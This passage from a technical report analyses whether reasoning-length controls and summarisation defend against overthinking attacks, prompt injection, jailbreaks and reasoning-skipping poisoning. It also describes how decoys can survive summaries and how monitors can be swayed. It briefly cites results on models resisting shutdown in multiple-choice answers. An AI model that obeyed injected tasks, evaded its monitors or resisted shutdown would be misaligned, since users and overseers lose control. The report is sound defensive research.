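| Entropy training, DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME 2024 | 15,843 → 6,839 | 63.3% → 57.1% |
| CoT-Valve, QwQ-32B-Preview | GSM8K | 741 → 225 | 95.1% → 94.9% |
| CoT-Valve, QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 6,827 → 4,629 | 14 of 30 → 13 of 30 |
| CoT-Valve, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 1,637 → 755 | 87.1% → 84.0% |
| CoT-Valve, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 12,360 → 9,039 | 14 of 30 → 11 of 30 |

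CoT-Valve's 70% reduction on GSM8K is the most impressive figure, but it applies to school-level problems and a large model. When the same method was applied to the smaller Llama model, its correct answers on AIME fell from 14 to 11. Xia and colleagues did not test TokenSkip on reasoning models, and left long-reasoning models for later work. On MATH-500 they also lowered the maximum length in line with the compression ratio, so truncation may account for part of that reduction.

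Li and colleagues' claim to maintain or improve accuracy holds only for GSM8K. Some of their AIME percentages don't fit a test of 30 questions, such as 57.14%, which is 16 out of 28. They may have excluded some runs, which would matter if those were the longest. In their comparison on MATH-500, TokenSkip cut token use by only 11% and lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while CoT-Valve cut token use by 48% and lowered accuracy by 10.6 points.

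### Newer methods

Researchers have since tried to make reasoning more efficient without applying one fixed rule to every trace. *ENTRA* (2026) criticises token-level methods such as TokenSkip for relying on importance scores that another model calculates in advance. *CtrlCoT* (2026) fine-tunes a model on reasoning compressed at two levels of detail, and *Think Less, Know More* (2026) switches between compression strategies from step to step.

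*Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) trains models with a penalty for redundant text instead of for length alone. Reasoning became about 40% shorter on mathematics questions, and the effect carried over to science and programming questions outside the training data. This is some of the better evidence that learned skipping can generalise, though only to other questions that aren't designed to prolong reasoning.

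A model can also skip reasoning steps without being trained to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a method that lowers the probability of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" during generation. This shortened responses on MATH-500 by about 1,000 tokens each, with little loss of accuracy.

Combining methods can save less than the sum of what each saves alone. Some operators prune a model, deleting part of its weights to make it cheaper to run. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that, on harder problems, training for shorter reasoning has less effect on pruned models than on full models.

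### Would the savings survive an attack?

No published work appears to test TokenSkip, CoT-Valve or entropy-based skipping against OverThink, ReasoningBomb, ExtendAttack or a similar attack. Any claim that these methods protect a service is inferred from their efficiency on ordinary requests. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues class most ways of shortening reasoning, including the kind of weight tuning that CoT-Valve uses, as efficiency measures that only indirectly reduce the resources an attack consumes.

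The closest experiment to an overthinking attack is in *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?* (2025), which tested TokenSkip on paraphrased prompts and prompts with substituted characters. TokenSkip still shortened the reasoning. But these changes only alter how a question is written, whereas an overthinking attack gives the model more work to do.

A decoy may leave few steps to skip. In a Sudoku, for example, each deduction may depend on the last, and with ExtendAttack, skipping one coded character could make the question unreadable. TokenSkip could still shorten each step, such as from "the code 104 stands for the letter h" to "104 h", but the trace would be long if there were enough characters to decode.

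An attacker can also make checking necessary. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that prolongs reasoning by planting contradictions in documents a model retrieves. In the pen problem, the check was redundant because nothing conflicted with the 408. But if one document mentioned 17 boxes and another 71, the model would have a good reason to check.

How much skipping steps helps during an attack depends on how much it shortens ordinary and malicious traces. Suppose that ordinary requests use 1,000 tokens, malicious ones use 16,000, and 10% of requests are malicious. Malicious requests then account for 64% of the computation. If CoT-Valve shortened ordinary traces by 70%, as it did on GSM8K, and malicious ones by 32%, as it did on AIME, they would use about 300 and 10,850 tokens. The total load would fall by 46%, but a malicious request would use about 36 times as many tokens as an ordinary one,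 up from 16 times, and malicious requests would account for 80% of the computation.

An operator who kept the same hardware would be better off, but one who bought less hardware because of the savings would be more vulnerable, because an attack would cut throughput to 20% of normal instead of 36%. Dynamic budgets carry the same risk.

Savings can be larger on harder questions, though. Li and colleagues' trained model saved 57% on AIME 2024 and 44% on the easier GSM8K. If malicious traces shrank as much as the AIME ones, amplification would fall from 16 to about 12.

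Nobody knows which pattern an attack would follow, because the training data contains nothing like an attack. TokenSkip and CoT-Valve were trained on mathematics solutions, and Li and colleagues dropped every training example that was still longer than 4,096 tokens after pruning. Liu and colleagues' ReasoningBomb traces averaged more than four times that length. Length alone may not be a problem, since Li and colleagues' model successfully shortened AIME traces that were also far longer than its training examples. But the AIME questions were still mathematics and were not written to prolong reasoning.

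An operator also has to trust the training data, because fine-tuning is the route that BadThink uses to lengthen reasoning.

Learned skipping is a soft budget, so the model can still run to the maximum length. Its most plausible use in defence is to make a lower hard limit tolerable. If ordinary GSM8K answers average 225 tokens instead of 741, a limit of three times the average falls from about 2,200 tokens to 675, and the worst-case request uses much less compute. Xia and colleagues' results give this some support. With the same 1,024-token limit on MATH-500, the model with TokenSkip at ratios of 0.7 to 0.9 was 1.3 to 2.6 points more accurate than the original. When they cut the original model's GSM8K reasoning to about half its length, accuracy fell to 7.0%, compared with 78.2% for TokenSkip at a ratio of 0.5.

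### An experiment that would test it

A direct test could train a version of the same open reasoning model with each method. It would also need a version trained on randomly shortened traces, to show whether the choice of steps matters. All the versions should have the same hard limit. The original model should also run with a lower limit that reduces its average output on ordinary prompts to that of the trained versions, because an operator could get that saving without any training.

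The researchers would test each version on easy and hard ordinary questions, then on OverThink decoys, ExtendAttack prompts and ReasoningBomb puzzles. They would record reasoning tokens, answer failures and accuracy, and separately count the runs that hit the limit, since a cut-off trace can look like a successfully shortened one. They would also mix malicious and ordinary requests on one server and measure how long the ordinary ones took.

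In the last stage, the researchers would mount an adaptive attack by retraining ReasoningBomb's puzzle-writing model against the step-skipping model. Step skipping would count as a defence if malicious prompts still produced shorter reasoning traces after this retraining, and if ordinary users got better service than with the lower limit alone.

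## Does summarising during generation reduce the load?

Summarising during generation reduces the memory a long request uses and the compute needed for each later token. Unlike learned step skipping, it doesn't shorten the trace the server has to generate, and the summaries usually add tokens of their own.

People also use the word "summary" for two things that save much less:

| Kind of summary | What it saves |
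|---|---|
| Replaces earlier reasoning in the model's context | Memory, and part of the work for each later token |
| Shows the user a short version of hidden reasoning | No reasoning computation |
| Shortens the final answer | Answer tokens only |

The earlier attack request used 18,800 reasoning tokens and produced a 140-token answer. Showing the user a summary doesn't reduce the number of reasoning tokens, and writing it takes a little more computation. Halving the answer's length would save 70 tokens, or 0.4% of the total.

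### Reasoning in rounds

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *InftyThink*, train a model to reason in rounds:

1. The model reads the question and writes a segment of reasoning, typically up to 4,000 tokens.
2. It writes a short summary of its progress.
3. The software starts a new round with only the question and the summary in the context.
4. The model continues from there and writes a new summary, which replaces the old one.
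5. The process ends when the model writes a conclusion instead of a summary, or after ten rounds.

The researchers built their training data from 220,000 mathematics problems with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. They split each trace at sentence or paragraph boundaries and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the summaries. This gave 333,000 examples, each covering one round. They fine-tuned seven models on these examples and, for comparison, on the original traces.

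The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on ordinary questions, were:

| Measure | Continuous reasoning | InftyThink |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 89.5% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 32.9% | 44.0% |
| Accuracy, GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 43.9% | 53.0% |
| Average tokens generated | 5,990 | 6,750 |
| Average running time per question | 1.69 seconds | 1.43 seconds |

InftyThink generated 13% more tokens in 15% less time. A 7-billion-parameter model can't write a single 6,000-token response in under two seconds on ordinary hardware, so the researchers were presumably processing many questions at once. The times therefore measure the hardware's overall throughput, and a single user might not see the same improvement.

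Average running time fell on all seven models. On the AIME questions, which tend to need the longest traces, it rose for three models, including from 10.0 to 13.0 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Attack traces are long too, so the average may overstate how well the method works as a defence. Accuracy gains shrank as the models got larger, and the two largest lost 0.5 and 0.8 points on MATH-500.

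A successor, *InftyThink+* (2026), keeps the same rounds but trains the model with reinforcement learning.

### The cost of a 32,000-token trace

Suppose that a model reasons for 32,000 tokens, in segments of 4,000 with summaries of 500, and ignore the prompt. Each new token has to attend to every token already in the context. If the context grows from a tokens to b, the number of these attention reads is about

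(b² − a²) / 2

For one continuous trace, that is 32,000² / 2, or 512 million. With summaries, the same reasoning takes eight rounds:

| Round | Context at start | Context at end | Attention reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4,500 | 10.125 million |
| 2 to 7, each | 500 | 5,000 | 12.375 million |
| 8 | 500 | 4,500 | 10 million |

The total is 10.125 + (6 × 12.375) + 10, or about 94 million reads. The context peaks at 5,000 tokens instead of 32,000. The last round ends in an answer, so the model writes seven summaries, which bring the generated tokens to 32,000 + (7 × 500) = 35,500. The model also reads each summary back in at the start of the next round, but it can process those tokens in parallel, and this step adds less than a million reads.

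Attention is only part of the work, so the total saving is less than fivefold. If the time per token has doubled by the time the context reaches 16,000 tokens, as in the earlier throughput example, the continuous trace takes as long as 64,000 tokens would with an empty context. The summarised trace takes as long as about 41,400, a saving of 35%. The linear cost model, which weights every token equally, would show an 11% increase. Summarising could therefore save the provider money while raising the bill for a customer who pays by the token.

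Short requests end before the first summary, so all the savings come from long ones. This is an advantage over step skipping, which may shorten ordinary traces more than malicious ones. But the effect on other users is small if computation is the bottleneck. If 10% of requests are malicious and use 32,000 tokens each, while ordinary ones use 1,000, summarising would raise the share of computing time left for ordinary requests from about 13% to 18%.

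Summarising helps more when memory is the bottleneck. A server whose key-value cache holds 160,000 tokens could fit five of the continuous requests at their longest, or 32 of the summarised ones.

### Compressing thoughts into a few tokens

*LightThinker* (2025) introduces a method that compresses the reasoning much more often and without writing a summary in words. It uses gist tokens, special tokens whose internal states the model learns to use as storage:

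1. The model writes a thought, which ends at a blank line.
2. It processes a fixed number of gist tokens, nine for the Qwen model in the tests and seven for the Llama model. While doing so, it can attend to the question, the earlier gist tokens and the thought it has just written.
3. The software removes the thought from the context and keeps the gist tokens.
4. The model writes its next thought from the question and the gist tokens alone.

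During training, an attention mask hides each finished thought from the text that follows, so the model can predict that text well only if it has stored the necessary information in the gist tokens. Training used about 17,000 examples.

They tested the method on four sets of ordinary questions, with a maximum output of 10,240 tokens. "Ordinary" in the table means a model trained on the same data without compression:

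| Measure | Qwen 7B, ordinary | Qwen 7B, LightThinker | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, LightThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 62.9% | 62.8% | 71.3% | 66.9% |
| Average peak context, tokens | 4,336 | 1,289 | 3,571 | 1,055 |
| Average running time per test set, hours | 13.7 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.3 |

Peak context fell by 70% on both models. The models also generated 15% and 13% fewer tokens, unlike those trained with InftyThink. The Llama model lost 4.4 points of accuracy and ran almost no faster, so the good results on Qwen may not hold for other models.

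Summarising during generation saves much more time on long outputs than on short ones. In a separate speed test, it cut time by 1–4% for outputs of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and by 44% for outputs of 32,000 tokens. Peak context at 32,000 tokens fell by 85%.

LightThinker does not cap memory use, however, because it keeps all its gist tokens, whereas InftyThink replaces its summary in every round. In the speed test, LightThinker compressed every 56 tokens into 8, so the context still grew, at about a seventh of the usual rate. A trace ten times as long would need roughly ten times as much memory.

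Like the Reasoning Safety Monitor, LightThinker relies on blank lines, so an attacker might prevent compression by making the model write one continuous paragraph. The LightThinker paper mentions that memory use can occasionally peak at high levels even on ordinary questions, because compression happens at irregular times.

### Why the rounds need a limit

Generation normally stops when a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account, is full. This limits the length of reasoning even when nothing else does. Summarisation deliberately removes this limit, and Yan and colleagues present "unbounded reasoning depth" as an advantage of InftyThink. It helps with very hard mathematics problems, but it would also help an attacker who wants the model to reason for too long.

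In the 32,000-token example, each extra round adds 4,500 generated tokens, while the context never exceeds 5,000. If a prompt kept the model from reaching a conclusion, 100 rounds would produce about 450,000 tokens. At the invented price of $10 per million, they would cost $4.50, compared with 32 cents for the continuous trace. From the 42nd round onwards, even the total attention reads would exceed the continuous trace's 512 million.

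InftyThink's limit of ten rounds stops this, but with segments and summaries of these sizes it allows 44,500 tokens, more than the trace whose load summarising was supposed to reduce. A limit of seven rounds would keep the total at 31,000. Limiting the rounds controls the total only if each round also has a hard length limit, because the model learned its usual segment length from training examples and an attack could make it write a much longer segment.

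A hard limit on the request's total tokens is more reliable, provided the count includes the summaries and doesn't reset when the context does. Software that checks only the current context length would never measure more than 5,000 tokens, however long the attack continued.

When the model reaches the limit, the server can force it to answer from the latest summary, which may contain a partial result. A low limit would still lose some correct answers, because the accuracy of Yan and colleagues' model on AIME kept rising until the tenth round.

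They introduced the limit to prevent infinite loops, although they found that well-trained models usually finish within a reasonable number of rounds. This is weak evidence that models would also finish when attacked, because 83% of the examples in the original training data were no longer than 8,000 tokens. Most of the examples would therefore have taught the model to finish in two or three rounds at most.

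The published results for InftyThink and LightThinker come from ordinary benchmark questions, not from prompts designed to prolong reasoning. Any benefit under attack is therefore an inference from how the methods handle long reasoning traces on ordinary questions. More broadly, a survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the resource use of agents' memory mechanisms as still largely unexplored.

### Compacting long conversations

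Model providers offer a related feature called compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation or agent session with a summary.

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that starts automatically when the input passes a threshold. The default is 150,000 tokens, and customers cannot set it below 50,000. A model working on a single ReasoningBomb puzzle uses about 19,000 tokens, so it would normally finish long before compaction began. The feature is more relevant to agents that accumulate text over many tool calls.

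In a newer version, the customer's application controls when to request a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the summarisation can run in the background while the conversation continues, and the application can keep recent turns word for word.

OpenAI offers automatic compaction too. If the context passes the threshold while the model is responding, the server compacts it and continues the same response. Compaction produces an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret.

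None of these features limits the total length of a session by itself. Anthropic's documentation shows how a developer can estimate the total by counting compactions. In its example, compaction starts at 100,000 tokens and the budget is 3 million, so the application asks the model to wrap up its work after 30 compactions.

That request is a soft budget, because the model may keep calling tools. To enforce a hard limit, the application has to stop calling the model. The estimate also leaves out many of the tokens the model reads. If an agent makes 20 calls while its context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, it reads about a million tokens before one compaction, although caching can make most of them cheaper.

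### When a summary loses something

In one example from the LightThinker experiments, compression lost a number the model needed to solve a school-level word problem. It should have kept 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000, but kept only the last two. The model had already found the correct answer in its reasoning, but then wrongly used 4,000 in its final solution.

The researchers report that such errors are frequent on GSM8K, the dataset the problem came from. These errors can't have led to many wrong answers overall, since accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.9% to 90.1% for Qwen and from 91.4% to 88.3% for Llama.

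Yan and colleagues found larger losses when they tried their method without training the model to work in rounds. They interrupted a 1.5-billion-parameter model every 4,000 tokens, had a model summarise the reasoning and told the first model to continue. When the model wrote its own summaries, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 34.7% to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With summaries by a 70-billion-parameter model, it fell to 31.9%. The researchers call the overall drop slight, which is fair for MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points, but not for GPQA. They suggest the model lost important information between rounds.

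InftyThink repeats the original question in every round, so it can lose the model's earlier reasoning but not a condition in the question. Compaction is more likely to lose the user's instructions because it also replaces what the user wrote. For example, a user might tell a coding agent at the start of a session never to change the customer database. If the summary leaves this out, the agent may change the database 50 turns later with no sign that it is breaking a rule. Keeping the most recent turns word for word would not help, because the instruction came much earlier.

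Developers can reduce the risk in several ways. Anthropic lets them replace the default summary prompt, so they could instruct the model to copy every standing instruction exactly. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, describes a warning that prompts the model to save important content to a separate memory before compaction. *LightThinker++* (2026) gives the model explicit operations to commit, fold and expand earlier steps, which should let it recover details that a compressed version leaves out. Expanding many steps would presumably use up some of the memory saved by folding them.

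Lost information can also make reasoning longer. If a summary leaves out an intermediate result, the model may have to work it out again in the next round. If later summaries leave it out too, the model could repeat the work until it reaches the limit.

One extreme result in the tests of LightThinker came from another method, SepLLM, which discards parts of the key-value cache without retraining the model. The model gradually lost its ability to write coherent text and often failed to end its responses. On Qwen, the average running time rose from 13.7 to 36.3 hours, and accuracy fell from 62.9% to 12.3%. Switching on a method like this during an attack could make a server's overload worse.

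### When a summary keeps an injected task

A summary can also preserve a task that the model should have dropped. In the earlier example, a user asks about the first human landing on Mars, and an attacker has put a long calculation at the top of the background article. After 4,000 tokens, the model might summarise its progress as "Steps 1 to 12 are done. Finish the remaining steps before answering the question about Mars." The model would then start the next round with the attacker's task as its own plan.

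This example is hypothetical, but instructions for writing a good summary make the outcome plausible. Anthropic's default prompt instructs the model to "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings". An unfinished decoy task has a state and next steps, so a developer who asks for more complete summaries to avoid losing constraints could also make the injected task more likely to stay in the summary.

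Removing the original article may not help once the decoy task is in the summary. Tools that look for instructions in untrusted documents might not check a summary written by the model. In InftyThink, the model also rereads the original prompt in each round. If the application has put the article in that prompt, the model rereads the decoy too, even when the summary omits it.

Summarisation could also help the user. If the summary records only facts relevant to the user's question, and the application leaves the article out of later rounds, the decoy could disappear after the first segment. The attack would then use a few thousand tokens instead of more than 10,000. But GPT-4o struggled to judge relevance when Kumar and colleagues used it as a filter.

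An application can delete untrusted text instead of rewriting it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results, such as the contents of a web page, and old reasoning from a conversation. If the application clears both before the model has repeated the decoy anywhere else, no copy remains. Clearing the page also removes any useful facts in it. The agent can recover them by fetching the page again, but this also brings back the decoy.

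Developers can read a plain-text summary and check it for a task the user never requested. They can't do this with OpenAI's encrypted items or with LightThinker's gist tokens, which are internal states rather than words. A provider that runs LightThinker could still log each thought before the software removes it from the context, and search the log for the decoy.

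## Does shorter reasoning make models easier to mislead?

Limiting a model's reasoning can protect the server but make the model easier to mislead. Some attackers want a wrong answer rather than a long one. Others hide instructions for the model in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection. Others word a dangerous request so that the model doesn't refuse it. A model sometimes detects these tricks while it reasons. If the server stops the reasoning after 500 tokens, a puzzle meant to take 19,000 does little damage, but the model may stop before it detects that an instruction to forward the user's passwords came from an email.

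### OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning

The best-known evidence that reasoning helps models resist attacks comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. They gave the models no special training against the attacks.

Many of the tests used arithmetic, because a wrong answer is easy to recognise. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, and the attacker could write anything there. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the space with examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model wrote an attack and revised it based on how it had failed, up to 25 times. Attacks with more examples worked more often, but for any given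 number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though not always steadily. With very little reasoning, the multiply-by-7 attack failed, probably because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern.

The researchers also planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read to answer a question. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

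Finally, 40 people tried to make o1-preview produce prohibited content, without knowing how much it was reasoning. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four:

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

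The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The middle levels barely differ, and 20 prompts per level are too few to rank them. The second row may exaggerate the benefit, because the prompts used at level 1 had succeeded against a model with more reasoning, while those used at level 5 had succeeded against one with less. The table gives levels rather than token counts, so an operator can't use it to choose a token limit.

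### Where more reasoning did not help

Extra reasoning made little difference when a second model rewrote harmful requests to remove the obvious bad intent. One rewrite turned a question about concealing dangerous plans into a request for a general comparison of privacy technologies. Such attacks succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, since a harmless-sounding answer may not break any rule. That is plausible, but it means the test is weak evidence about requests near the edge of a policy, which a real attacker would probably try.

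The study also found that, at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in a typical case. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and describe the model as trapped in unproductive loops. They suggest that an attacker could use up the model's allowance on work unrelated to the safety rules, and their automated attacker found some attacks of this kind.

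A hard limit could make such a distraction more dangerous. If a decoy uses up the 9,500 tokens reserved for reasoning and the server then forces an answer, the model may respond without having considered whether the request was safe. The study didn't test a decoy together with a forced answer.

### What changes when the attacker can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to cut off long traces and to extend short ones by adding the word "Wait". The budgets ran from 100 to 16,000 tokens, except in the tool test, where the higher figure is for 8,000:

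| Desired behaviour | Model | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer ignores an injected instruction | QwQ-32B | About 35% | About 75% |
| Final answer keeps a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | About 60% | About 80% |
| Model refuses a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | About 70% | About 70% |
| Reasoning contains no injected content | R1-Qwen-14B | About 90% | Below 20% |
| Model makes no unsafe tool call while reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | About 87% |

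The results for injected instructions and secrets agree with OpenAI's if only the final answer counts. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to explicit rules in the prompt, such as an order not to follow instructions in the data. More reasoning gives the model more chance to apply these rules.

The results reverse when the attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a trace of L tokens reveals something is at least

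1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the risk is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In real traces the risk varies from token to token, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

The fall from 90% to below 20% is also less serious than it sounds, because a model can mention an injected instruction in its trace and then reject it. The researchers consider this result less worrying in practice. But an attacker obtains secrets and dangerous instructions as soon as they appear in visible text, so a shorter trace can be safer when those are the risk.

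Hiding the reasoning helps only partly. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also do harm before it reaches an answer. The evidence for this is preliminary because the researchers only simulated the tools with a prompt.

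*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attacks on newer models still worked better when the attacker could see the target's reasoning. Even with the reasoning hidden, the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood only 87% of attacks limited to 150 queries and 66% of those given the full query allowance.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

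Longer reasoning can also make models easier to mislead. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions with irrelevant material in the middle. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add several sentences about probability, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distracting sentences, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. The models kept returning to the irrelevant details, much as they work through an OverThink decoy, although these distractions contained no instruction.

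The researchers ran "controlled" tests, in which the prompt asked for a certain amount of reasoning, and "natural" tests, in which they collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's steep fall appeared only in the natural tests, where the model may have produced longer traces because its reasoning had already gone wrong. Stopping a long trace early might therefore not produce the correct answer that a short one reached.

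On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy. The safety results were mixed. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers don't show how the models would behave.

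### Why the three studies need not conflict

The effect of longer reasoning depends on the task. If a prompt contains a clear rule and a hidden instruction that breaks it, more reasoning gives the model more chances to notice the conflict. In the counting questions, the obvious answer was correct, so further reasoning mostly gave the model more chances to abandon it. When a policy is unclear, a model can reason at length without working out which answer the policy requires.

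Tests also differ in what they count as a success. A long trace can leak a password and still end in a safe answer, so it would pass a test that checks only the answer but fail one that checks the reasoning.

The studies also change reasoning length in different ways. Effort levels let the model decide when to stop, while budget forcing interrupts it or makes it continue. The gain for QwQ-32B is measured across the whole range from 100 to 16,000 tokens, so an operator who lowers a limit from 16,000 to 8,000 would probably lose less protection than the full gain.

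*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when a model already has some resistance, for instance because it was trained on similar attacks. If so, a well-defended model could lose more protection from shorter reasoning than a weakly defended one.

### Tests on newer models

The most direct recent test of prompt injection found only a small effect. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small model to write injected instructions and tested it on 560 cases in which an agent handled shopping, code or everyday tasks. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the success rates were:

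| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Switching from high to low reasoning effort gave the attacker only about two more successes per hundred attempts, though the effect is in the same direction as OpenAI's earlier findings. Yin and colleagues did not retrain the attacker for each setting, so an attacker trained against low effort might do better.

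More reasoning also does not reliably remove behaviour planted through poisoned training data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack that made a model insert advertisements succeeded about 80% of the time at every reasoning budget. An attack that planted a misconception became less effective as the budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then regained its effect at 4,096 and above.

Limiting an agent's turns may not help against injection either. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), raising the maximum from three turns to five or seven made no clear difference when the agent encountered the hostile text within its first three turns. The main test used GPT-4o-mini, which is old and not a reasoning model.

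A limit can make a model look more resistant than it is. In the tests for *INFUSE* (2026), injection succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average but in only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because runs hit a spending cap and ended early. An agent that stops before doing anything can't obey an attacker or finish the user's task. Tests of a budget should therefore count failures to answer separately from successful resistance.

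### Attacks that stop the reasoning too early

If reasoning helps a model resist being misled, an attacker may try to shorten that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "Think Less" attack. When they combined it with repeated examples of the wrong behaviour, o1-mini became considerably easier to mislead, but o1-preview was less affected.

People have since tried similar ideas against agents. The attack categories in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a large public competition, include telling the agent to suppress its doubts and planting fake reasoning for it to adopt.

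Stopping a model's reasoning early can also prevent it from answering at all. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks on DeepSeek-R1 that can produce an empty response. A badly placed token limit causes the same failure for the user, but in these attacks the server does very little work.

An alarm for excessive token use would miss these attacks, because they make the model use fewer tokens. Zaremba and colleagues suggest also flagging unusually short reasoning. For risky actions, such as sending money, a server could set a minimum as well as a maximum number of reasoning tokens and prompt the model to continue if it stops too soon. A minimum would not guarantee that the model used the extra tokens to check the action.

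### One stopping mechanism, two uses

*To Think or Not to Think*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, shows that attackers and defenders can both exploit the marker that ends a model's reasoning. Given an empty reasoning section in advance, seven open models skipped reasoning on at least 90% of AIME questions, and their token counts and accuracy both fell by about 80%.

An attacker can't normally edit the server's template, so the researchers built attacks that make the model skip its reasoning on its own. One poisons the training data, and another adds optimised text to a request. Poisoning a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model cut its accuracy by 27% on MATH-500 and by 75% on the harder AIME questions. Extra training that taught a small model to resume its reasoning lowered the added text's success rate from 100% to about 77%, but barely affected the poisoned model.

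The attacks require knowing the target's markers, so Zhu and colleagues could not use them on closed models such as o1. Changing the markers may not be a lasting defence. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that old-style reasoning tags still influenced some models that no longer use them, including GLM 5.3.

The defensive version is called Monitoring of Thought. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini in the tests, checks the reasoning every 200 tokens. If it classifies the reasoning as sufficient, the software inserts the marker that ends reasoning, and the larger model answers. With different instructions, the same monitor stops reasoning that looks unsafe.

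On ordinary mathematics questions, the monitor cut token use by 55% to 74% on four DeepSeek-R1 models, with no loss of accuracy. After including the computation used by the monitor itself, the average saving in computation was about 50%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety version reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 4% on the 32-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 10% on the smallest model.

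The main results don't report how often the model refuses harmless requests. This matters because a monitor that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly on HarmBench. The efficiency tests contained no prompts designed to cause overthinking. The monitor also reads text that an attacker may have influenced. If that text causes the monitor to classify the reasoning as sufficient, the defence itself will end the reasoning early.

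### Sending a request to a weaker model

Some services send easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a better model. An attacker who makes a request look easy might therefore reach a model that is easier to mislead. Attacks on dynamic budgets do the reverse and make a request look hard.

Results from Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of model could matter much more than reasoning effort. The same trained attacker succeeded in 69.6% of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Luna and 18.3% against the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra. That is a gap of 51 points, compared with about 2 points between low and high effort. The researchers trained the attacker against both models and did not test a service that chooses between them, so the size of the risk in practice is uncertain.

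Overload could cause the same downgrade. If a service switches everyone to a weaker model when its queue grows, an attacker could first send puzzles that use up capacity and then try injections against the weaker model. An operator can reduce this risk by withholding sensitive tools from that model or by delaying requests that need them.

### Cutting reasoning short or training a model to be brief

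For unsafe requests, cutting reasoning short seems to do less harm than the injection results might suggest. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) cut the reasoning of four open models at different points and generated eight answers from each. When they kept the first 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token.

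With reasoning switched on, three of the four models became more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, became more likely to refuse both. Removing reasoning could therefore make one model too cautious and another too permissive.

Training a model to be brief changes its weights and can affect safety in other ways. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared several methods on Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to make a model follow a length target. The researchers' own method, DPO, trains it on pairs of answers in which the shorter one is also better. HarmBench measures the share of safe responses to harmful requests, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes:

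| Method | Average tokens on HarmBench | Safe responses, HarmBench | Harmful task completion, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 682 | 68.8% | 55.5% |
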